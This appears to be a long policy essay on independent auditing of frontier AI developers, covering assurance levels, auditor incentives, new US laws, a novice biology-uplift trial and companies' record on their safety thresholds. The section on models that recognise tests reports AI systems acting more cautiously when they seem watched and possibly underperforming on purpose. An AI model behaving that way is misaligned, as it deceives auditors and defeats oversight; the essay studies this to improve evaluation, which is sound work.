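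An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. If the company had run its test five times and reported the lowest score, the auditor would have a good chance of finding the other four scores in the logs. The auditor can also find negligence and differences between policy and practice, but only in the areas sampled. An AAL-2 audit can't rule out a long-running effort to hide something, such as a secret training run.

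AAL-3 should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. To do this, the auditor needs compute accounting, which tracks what the company's computers have been doing and shows any unexplained time. The auditor still has to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one member of the audit team is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the equipment, or colluded with several outsiders, might escape detection.

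Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out significant deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. It could still miss tricks that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. When they wrote, they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

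So audits at the levels that auditors can reach first are much better at finding mistakes than lies. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That seems a reasonable start, but neither level should do much to reassure a reader who suspects a company of lying.

A higher assurance level doesn't improve a weak criterion, so even an AAL-4 audit could only show, almost beyond doubt, that a company stayed within a lax limit.

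An audit's conclusions can also go out of date. The paper proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when these change materially. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they occur, and leave the fastest changes to automated monitoring. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

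### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. The auditors visit three times, measure the pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

On paper, this system already had many of the rules that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

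But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors presumably didn't take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

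- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning;
- from the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

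Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower ones. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants with the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

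The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

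Even so, the experiment is evidence against relying on licensing alone. Auditors in the old system had certificates, workload limits and compulsory rotation, but more than a quarter of their audits still contained a false pass.

### What carries over to a few AI companies

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and it may be worse. A Gujarat auditor who annoyed a plant's owner could lose a fee, but an AI evaluator who annoys a developer could also lose early access to its next model, which many evaluators need for their research and reputation.

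The effect on emissions is less certain to carry over to AI, because it also depended on Gujarat's numerical limits and a regulator that punished violations. If an honest auditor reports that an AI company met its own weak threshold, the company has no particular reason to change anything. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards to measure against, and they found few in existing law. Better auditors would make external thresholds more useful but would not replace them.

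With so few companies, an overseer would do better to repeat part of every audit than to repeat whole audits chosen at random. If six companies are each audited once a year and each audit has a 20 percent chance of being repeated, there is a 26 percent chance that none is repeated in a given year. But if an auditor misreports the results of 10 out of 100 tests, a second team that reruns 20 of the tests at random has about a 90 percent chance of rerunning at least one of the misreported ones.

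That works for tests a second team can rerun on the same version of the model. It works much less well for judgments on which two honest auditors might disagree, such as whether the safety staff have real authority. Paying auditors for accuracy has the same problem, since someone first has to know the right answer.

Random assignment is also less effective when few auditors are eligible. Suppose there are eight qualified auditors, but three already test models for the company and two employ people who own its shares. That leaves three, and the company can probably guess which one it will get. It still couldn't dismiss that auditor, which might matter more than the randomness.

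Ordinary limits on an auditor's dependence on one client don't fit AI well either. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that served only six AI companies, with equal fees from each, would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each one. It would need other clients or a higher limit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher one. But a higher limit would allow the dependence that the rule is meant to prevent.

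### Who pays the auditor

A common requirement is that an auditor's fee not depend on the result. This stops the crudest kind of pressure, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

| Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
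|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Needs no new institution | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| A pool run by a regulator | Closest to the Gujarat experiment | Depends on a competent regulator that can resist lobbying |
| A levy on the industry | No single company can cut off the money | The companies may all prefer gentle auditors |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover | They have less reason to care about harms they exclude |
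| Business customers | They want to know if the product is safe for them | Each may wait for another to pay |

Insurers have a reason to audit carefully, because an overoptimistic audit would cost them money. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and a policy with a $500 million limit gives the insurer little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $5 billion or $500 billion. According to the paper itself, insurance will probably be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models. An audit paid for by insurers could therefore cover the everyday risks very well but give too little attention to the risks of development.

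Customers also have more reason to check some risks than others. A bank cares whether the chatbot it uses gives false answers, but it has less reason to pay someone to check how the developer guards an unreleased model.

A levy or a regulator's pool seems better suited to catastrophic risks. In a hypothetical scheme, six companies each pay $1.5 million a year into a pool, so none can save money by finding a more agreeable auditor. The pool spends $6 million on six audits and has $3 million left for repeat checks and administration.

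Who chooses the auditor matters as well as who pays. If each company picked its own auditor and the pool paid the bill, agreeable auditors would still get the most work. Alternatively, a regulator could choose the auditor and the company could pay it a fixed fee directly. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid and who chose, so its results can't show which matters more.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the market grew much further. The six signatories of the White House accord have instead promised to hire their own auditors by then.

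### Licences, registers and an auditor of auditors

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date bars anyone unregistered from carrying out a "covered AI audit".

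The governor's office called these the first US standards for independent AI audits, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Much of their content has yet to be written. Under SB 813, the agency convenes working groups of interested parties to establish the standards and procedures, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, a summary by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws.

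Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a review of whether a developer complies with its framework could well count. A review that only checked promises made in the White House accord might not, because the accord isn't state law.

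The timing is also odd. California will register auditors even though SB 53, its main law on the most capable models, doesn't require audits. Illinois requires audits starting in 2028, a year before California's register is due.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Separate state regimes could become a burden if auditors eventually need a different licence in every state. OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

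Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, which Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027.

A register can keep out people with no relevant skills, and the threat of removal gives auditors something to lose, but someone has to find out which auditors deserve removal. Brundage and colleagues propose giving this job to an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

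The new body would be a private non-profit, partly so that it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. It would write standards for audits, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. A government would have to approve its standards. To make it harder for any one interest to take control, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing.

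Accreditation would have tiers. Everyone would start with the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in a specialty such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead.

The PCAOB is a less encouraging model for how auditors are paid. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but it wasn't adopted. As of 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. An AI overseer that inspected auditors but let companies keep choosing and paying them would repeat that compromise. Inspections might still help a good deal, since the repeat checks in Gujarat were a kind of inspection, but the overseer would have to redo some of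 the tests, not just read the auditor's files.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, will probably produce the first large group of company-wide AI audits. According to Mascellino, it describes four layers of control. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. An independent board committee oversees all this and receives the reports.

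This structure is sensible and resembles how large companies already handle financial controls. Its weakness is that nobody has to follow it, because the accord creates no new legal requirements. The accord does leave open the possibility that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan lists:

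| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance meeting of the independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

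An auditor who starts on 31 December will have little from the accord to measure against. The auditor will be able to check whether the internal team exists and whether the company has published its roadmap. The accord's one fairly concrete expectation about models is that companies should ensure their models don't hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. Beyond that, the auditor will need criteria from elsewhere, such as the company's published safety framework, SB 53, or the EU Code of Practice if the company has signed it.

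From 31 January the auditor can use the company's minimum internal standards. But each of the six companies sets its own, so the minimum could differ between them. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls are working, and a control that meets a weak standard counts as working. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which auditors could later use across all six.

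Time will limit the first reports too. An auditor hired at the end of December could finish an AAL-1 audit by spring, but an AAL-2 audit would take longer. Publishing the auditor's report is not part of the four layers or the December dates, so outsiders may not learn which level the auditor reached.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, clear statements of what the auditor left out, and independent review of the auditor's work.

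Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from a rule requiring accreditation, so her remedies should be treated with care. Her description of the gap is more credible. The December commitments did nothing to close that gap, since they set a date for hiring an auditor but did not specify qualifications or a test of independence.

The closest thing to an official reply is Trump's view that the companies should police themselves. Supporters of the accord could argue more convincingly that a strict definition of independence written in September might have excluded most of the specialist evaluators, who already work with the companies, and left the job to accountants who know little about AI. It may be wiser to start with imperfect auditors and tighten the rules as the field grows. But starting with imperfect auditors would also be a reason to have them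 disclose their conflicts from the start, which would take almost no effort and exclude nobody.

The order of the deadlines makes this more pressing, because a company that hires its auditor in December and writes its standards in January may ask the auditor for advice on them. Desai warns about firms that evaluate controls they helped to design, and an auditor who helped to write the standards would be in much the same position.

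### Cost and scarce staff

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for any company the Illinois audit law covers, so cost is a weak objection for the largest developers.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Desai worries that an expensive audit process would shut them out and leave gaps in the market. But if audits stay voluntary, careful companies would pay for them and careless ones would skip them to save money. Both problems point towards requiring audits only for the most capable models, with cheaper checks for the rest.

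Staff are harder to find than funding. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff.

The assurance level mostly determines whether that is enough. Suppose the field has 300 specialists, and an AAL-2 audit takes 15 of them six months. Auditing six companies once a year would take 45 person-years, or 15 percent of the field's time. If AAL-3 needed 40 people permanently at each company, the six companies would need 240 specialists, or 80 percent of the field. These team sizes are guesses, but they suggest that AAL-2 is manageable for the leading companies and that AAL-3 would need a much larger profession or a lot of automation.

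Strict independence makes the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand these models own shares in the companies or used to work there. Under the paper's compromise, a lead auditor may not hold shares in the audited company, but other team members may if they disclose them. Recent employees could do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors. Academic researchers, including graduate students, could train for accreditation and work on audits part-time.

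Under this compromise, the lead auditor's independence doesn't help much if a subcontractor who owns shares in the company runs the only test that matters. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could be a front for someone else, and suggest that leads sign their findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Having someone with no stake in the company repeat the most important tests would probably be a better safeguard.

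Fear of lawsuits could shrink the pool of auditors further. An auditor whose critical report lowers a company's share price may face a claim far larger than its fee. It might sensibly turn down the riskiest companies, where an audit would be most useful. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. This protection would have to be narrow, because auditors who could never be sued for careless reports would have less reason to be careful.

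### Security

The evidence that makes an audit convincing is often what a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal, so companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors access. This concern is weakest at AAL-1, where the auditor mainly uses an API, and strongest at AAL-3, where the auditor has full access to every model.

Supervised rooms and limited access deal with part of the problem. A secure test environment can keep the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the test questions, which it could otherwise use to train its next model.

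The company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors, so that no one person could leak everything. But an audit in which nobody sees all the material is more prone to the abstraction errors that a company-wide audit is supposed to avoid, so at least the lead auditor probably needs to see how the pieces fit together.

More technical methods are promising but immature. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK institute to test software that lets an evaluator test a model while both the model and the questions stay private, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A company might one day use one to prove that it is running the model the auditor approved, without revealing the model's weights. These proofs still take too much computing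 power to be practical at scale.

US regulators of nuclear plants and the largest banks embed inspectors who see roughly what employees see. An AI company could do the same with a few thoroughly vetted auditors. This may be safer than giving a larger team brief access every year, since fewer people would handle sensitive material. However, auditors who spend years inside a company can start to think like its staff.

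Companies could also use security as an excuse to refuse auditors access. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses without adequate justification, and would have an arbitrator settle disputes. Such a company could still withhold its training logs, for example, but it would not get a clean report, because the auditor could state that it had been unable to rule out an undisclosed training run.

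## The case that AI risk cannot yet be measured well enough to audit

Some critics think that even an auditor with full access and no conflicts of interest could not yet measure AI risk well enough for an audit. A capability threshold requires the auditor to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, and a limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is. The critics' case applies equally to thresholds set by companies and by outsiders, and who set the threshold matters much less if the auditor can only guess whether it has been crossed.

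Anthropic concedes part of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of its 2026 framework. The company says that preset capability levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had passed it because the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give "dispositive answers".

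### Tests that stand in for the danger

A test score is useful to an auditor only if it rises and falls with the danger. Many biology tests consist of questions written by experts, and the leading models beat experts on some of these tests. But making a pathogen also takes steady hands, sterile technique and the ability to recognize sick cells, which written questions don't measure. A model could score very well and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. A test of textbook knowledge could also understate the danger from a model that is good at talking a beginner through a failed experiment.

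Anthropic calls biology a "zone of ambiguity" because its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons, which is close to what an auditor would most want to know.

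### A trial with 153 novices

A more direct approach is to give the model to novices and see what they can make. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks.

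The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had no protocol and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

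Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Someone predicting the result from the models' benchmark scores would probably have expected the AI group to do much better.

The result doesn't show that the models were useless, though. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent interval around that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of the group managed to grow the cells, against 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in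 advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

If a company had promised extra safeguards once a model doubled a novice's chance of success, an auditor could not tell from these results whether the models had reached that threshold, because both ranges include 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling). A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

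Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. The researchers warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users could do better. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even this unusually direct measurement was partly a proxy for the real danger.

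### Weak elicitation

The novices may not have got the most out of the models. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. That is realistic for ordinary beginners, but the trial may understate the danger from beginners who are good with AI.

Companies' own tests can have the same problem, as with the invented model whose score rose from 44 to 53 when more skilled people tested it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a model from September 2026, describes a real case. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the model could use tools for two hours and process a million tokens (small chunks of text), which would cost a customer about $50. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours, at a wage of perhaps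 $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources. If the model's score is still rising when its budget runs out, the test shows only the minimum it can do. The reviewers want Anthropic to give the model more computing time, show how the score changes as the budget grows, or justify the current budget.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American, September 2026) describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models gave more cautious answers and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

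Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when auditors are testing how it tends to behave. If it behaves more carefully in audits than in public use, its safeguards will look better in the audit than they are. In tests of what a model can do, recognition is a problem mainly if the model then underperforms on purpose. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are trying to work out how a model that detects that it is being watched would behave outside tests. They can't answer that just by running more of the tests it recognises.

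### Catastrophes too rare to count

Even perfect tests of a model's abilities would not give the probability of a catastrophe, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. To be 95 percent confident, from the record alone, that a company's risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year, an auditor would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Six companies together would take about 5,000 years to build up that record, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

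The usual substitute for measurement is expert judgment, and the novice trial offers a rare chance to check it. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others would complete the core tasks. In fact, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the others did. The researchers' own planning assumptions, 40.4 and 18.8 percent, were even further off. All of these forecasts were for an eight-week experiment with a clear definition of success. There is little reason to expect the same people to do better on a catastrophe that has never happened, and no one can run an experiment to check their forecasts of it.

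### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Several of these difficulties came up in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers help designing novel weapons that would normally require extremely specialised expertise. Anthropic already treated earlier models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

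It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, much of which came from people using the model on research problems. Of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered.

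Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these releases, agrees with the decision, but he describes such judgments as ultimately a matter of "vibes" and wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He worries more about a sudden rise in ability, with each new model improving modestly on the last until someone finds a way around the remaining weaknesses and the danger jumps. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

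An auditor could confirm every figure above and still not know whether a feasibility score of 5 would have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic could fix that by specifying the threshold score before the next test. It would be much harder to show in advance that the score can't jump from 3 to 8 with the next model.

The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had reached a similar position two months earlier. They agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also found no sign that any third party had checked the biology and chemistry judgment before release, although outsiders had reviewed other risks.

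### The charge of false reassurance

Some sceptics conclude from this that an audit may reassure people more than it informs them. The clearest version of this argument is *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. The essay argues that evaluators can't establish that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute says openly that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Yet in the author's experience, people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent.

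The author also objects that evaluation lets companies carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger, when they should first have to show that their work won't kill everyone. One reader added that telling non-specialists a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may do harm even when it is true, because they will worry less about later models.

The critics Krywko interviewed make a narrower case against a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that a promised slowdown was real. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural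 capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive findings, though Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

A friendly auditor with a redacted report could easily produce the false comfort that the essay describes, though neither objection is a case against auditing itself.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because the essay relies on its author's experience. It also matters that, without an audit, people would usually have the company's own account of its safety, which is unlikely to alarm them more than an audit would.

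### Checking facts instead of the total risk

One reply is that auditors can learn something useful without measuring the whole risk. Brundage and colleagues want them to assess companies' safety and security practices, which leave records. With Mythos 5.2, an auditor could check whether Anthropic counted every participant, whether the graders worked independently, and whether the exercise used the same model that Anthropic released. These checks need non-public information. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, has run a pilot that demonstrates one way to provide it, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

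Some facts about AI systems could become very hard to fake. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks audits are worthless, but only a partial answer to the charge of false reassurance, because readers can still mistake confirmed facts for evidence of low risk. For example, an article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could allow an insurance market for frontier AI, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic risks. But to price coverage for a catastrophe, an insurer needs some estimate of its probability, which even a perfect record of who approved a release doesn't provide.

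### Acting when the evidence is unclear

Safety margins can absorb some measurement error, and the novice trial shows that a rule's wording can determine whether a company must act on uncertain results. If the rule requires safeguards once a trial shows that AI doubles a novice's chance of success, the company would not have had to act on the 2025 results. It would have had to add safeguards if the rule required them unless a trial ruled out a doubling, because the range of the estimate went up to 2.62. An auditor could apply either rule to the same uncertain data and get a clear answer.

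The second rule also moves the burden of proof towards the company, which is much of what the ControlAI adviser wants. A small or careless trial has a wide range, so a company that wanted to avoid unnecessary safeguards would have a reason to run a better one. Anthropic has acted similarly, adding safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The rule has a bigger downside when the required action is to stop development, since a company might then have to abandon a harmless model for lack of data.

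A margin also has to be about as large as the error it covers. This is possible when the error comes from weak elicitation, because outside testers can measure how much ability was missed, but not when a model hides its ability. Past growth is also an uncertain guide to how large the margin should be. If four models in a row each gained 5 points on a test, a 10-point margin looks generous, but it is too small if the fifth gains 30.

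### Combining the evidence

A structured safety argument does not rely on any single test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument about misaligned models from eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and later ones concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether existing safeguards would contain the harm. An outsider can challenge a particular claim, or the step from the claims to the conclusion, as METR did with an earlier Anthropic risk report.

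Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they fail for different reasons. If four checks each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous model, and their failures are independent, all four will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if they fail together because the model recognises all of them as tests, the chance that all four miss it is still 30 percent. Anthropic's report lists two limitations that could each undermine several of the report's claims at once: models may recognise tests, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

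### Saying what the audit could have missed

An auditor can also state the limits in the report, but they have to be specific to be much use. Readers learn very little from "Further research is needed", whereas Hong and colleagues' 36 percent shows how easily their trial could have missed a large effect. The auditor could give a similar figure next to each main finding and list the dangers nobody tested for.

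The UK institute's caution hasn't satisfied the ControlAI adviser, and companies will probably quote the verdict more often than its limits. Another reader of the essay defended evaluators more broadly, arguing that they helped get AI laws passed and that any adequate regime will need their methods. US drug makers didn't have to prove both safety and effectiveness until 1962, after decades of weaker rules. On this view, an audit too imperfect to prove a company's case is still a step towards making the company prove it.

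### What the replies leave standing

Weak elicitation now looks like the most manageable of the four problems, because more time, money and independent testers reduce it, and auditors can check how hard the testers tried. Better trials could considerably improve validity, at least for dangers that researchers can study safely. But the trials would have to run much faster, or companies would have to hold models back until they had the results.

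Models' ability to recognise tests is a harder problem, and the experts disagree about what to do. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, so auditors need tests that look like ordinary use but include dangers that haven't yet appeared in it.

None of the replies establishes how often rare catastrophes happen. This weakens numerical limits on risk more than capability thresholds, because an auditor can observe a model completing a task. With a numerical limit, the auditor can reject a plainly careless estimate. But if a careful company and a careful auditor reach figures ten times apart, the available evidence may not show which is right.

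## Whether AI companies have kept to their own thresholds

Weak tests do less harm if companies add safeguards whenever they are in doubt than if they settle every doubt in their own favour. Several models have now come close to a threshold or reached one, so there is a short record of what companies do at that point, nearly all of it about Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company whose model reaches a threshold can keep its promise, break it, or change the threshold first. Suppose the invented company that promised extra safeguards at a score of 50 has a new model that scores 53. Releasing the model without the safeguards would break the promise. The company could avoid that by first raising the threshold to 60, but the public would be exposed to the same model without the safeguards.

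Developers also carry out most evaluations of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers carried out 68 percent of these. There were few outside evaluators, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

### Requirements that Anthropic missed

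The clearest broken commitments are ones that Anthropic itself reported in October 2024. Its policy required evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late, according to the disclosure as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. The disclosure also covered the weak elicitation and the missing sixfold safety margin.

An outside reviewer could have found the late round of testing by comparing two dates. The delay was probably the least important of the three problems, because a model is unlikely to become much more dangerous in three days, while weak elicitation can miss an ability the model already has. A reviewer who only counted breaches would give all three the same weight.

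These breaches are public because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. A company that never checked would seem to have a better record, so the number of known breaches partly reflects how candid a company is.

### Promises that Anthropic changed first

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company originally promised to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards but had not defined ASL-4, having already removed the promise from its policy.

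A journalist found this by comparing the old and new texts. After publication, Obsolete added a clarification and a further response from Anthropic. The company's version history page didn't explicitly highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. So Anthropic had disclosed the change, although few readers would have found it.

The policy also allowed delays in safeguards. In two successive versions from around that time, Anthropic committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't immediately put ASL-3 safeguards in place for a model that needed them, until it could (Anthropic; Anthropic, next version). Missing safeguards were therefore not necessarily a breach, and Anthropic decided what interim risk was acceptable.

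The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic said the new version was meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors, which is a reasonable argument for giving up such a promise. But that was also true when Anthropic made the promise, which would matter only when keeping it hurt the company.

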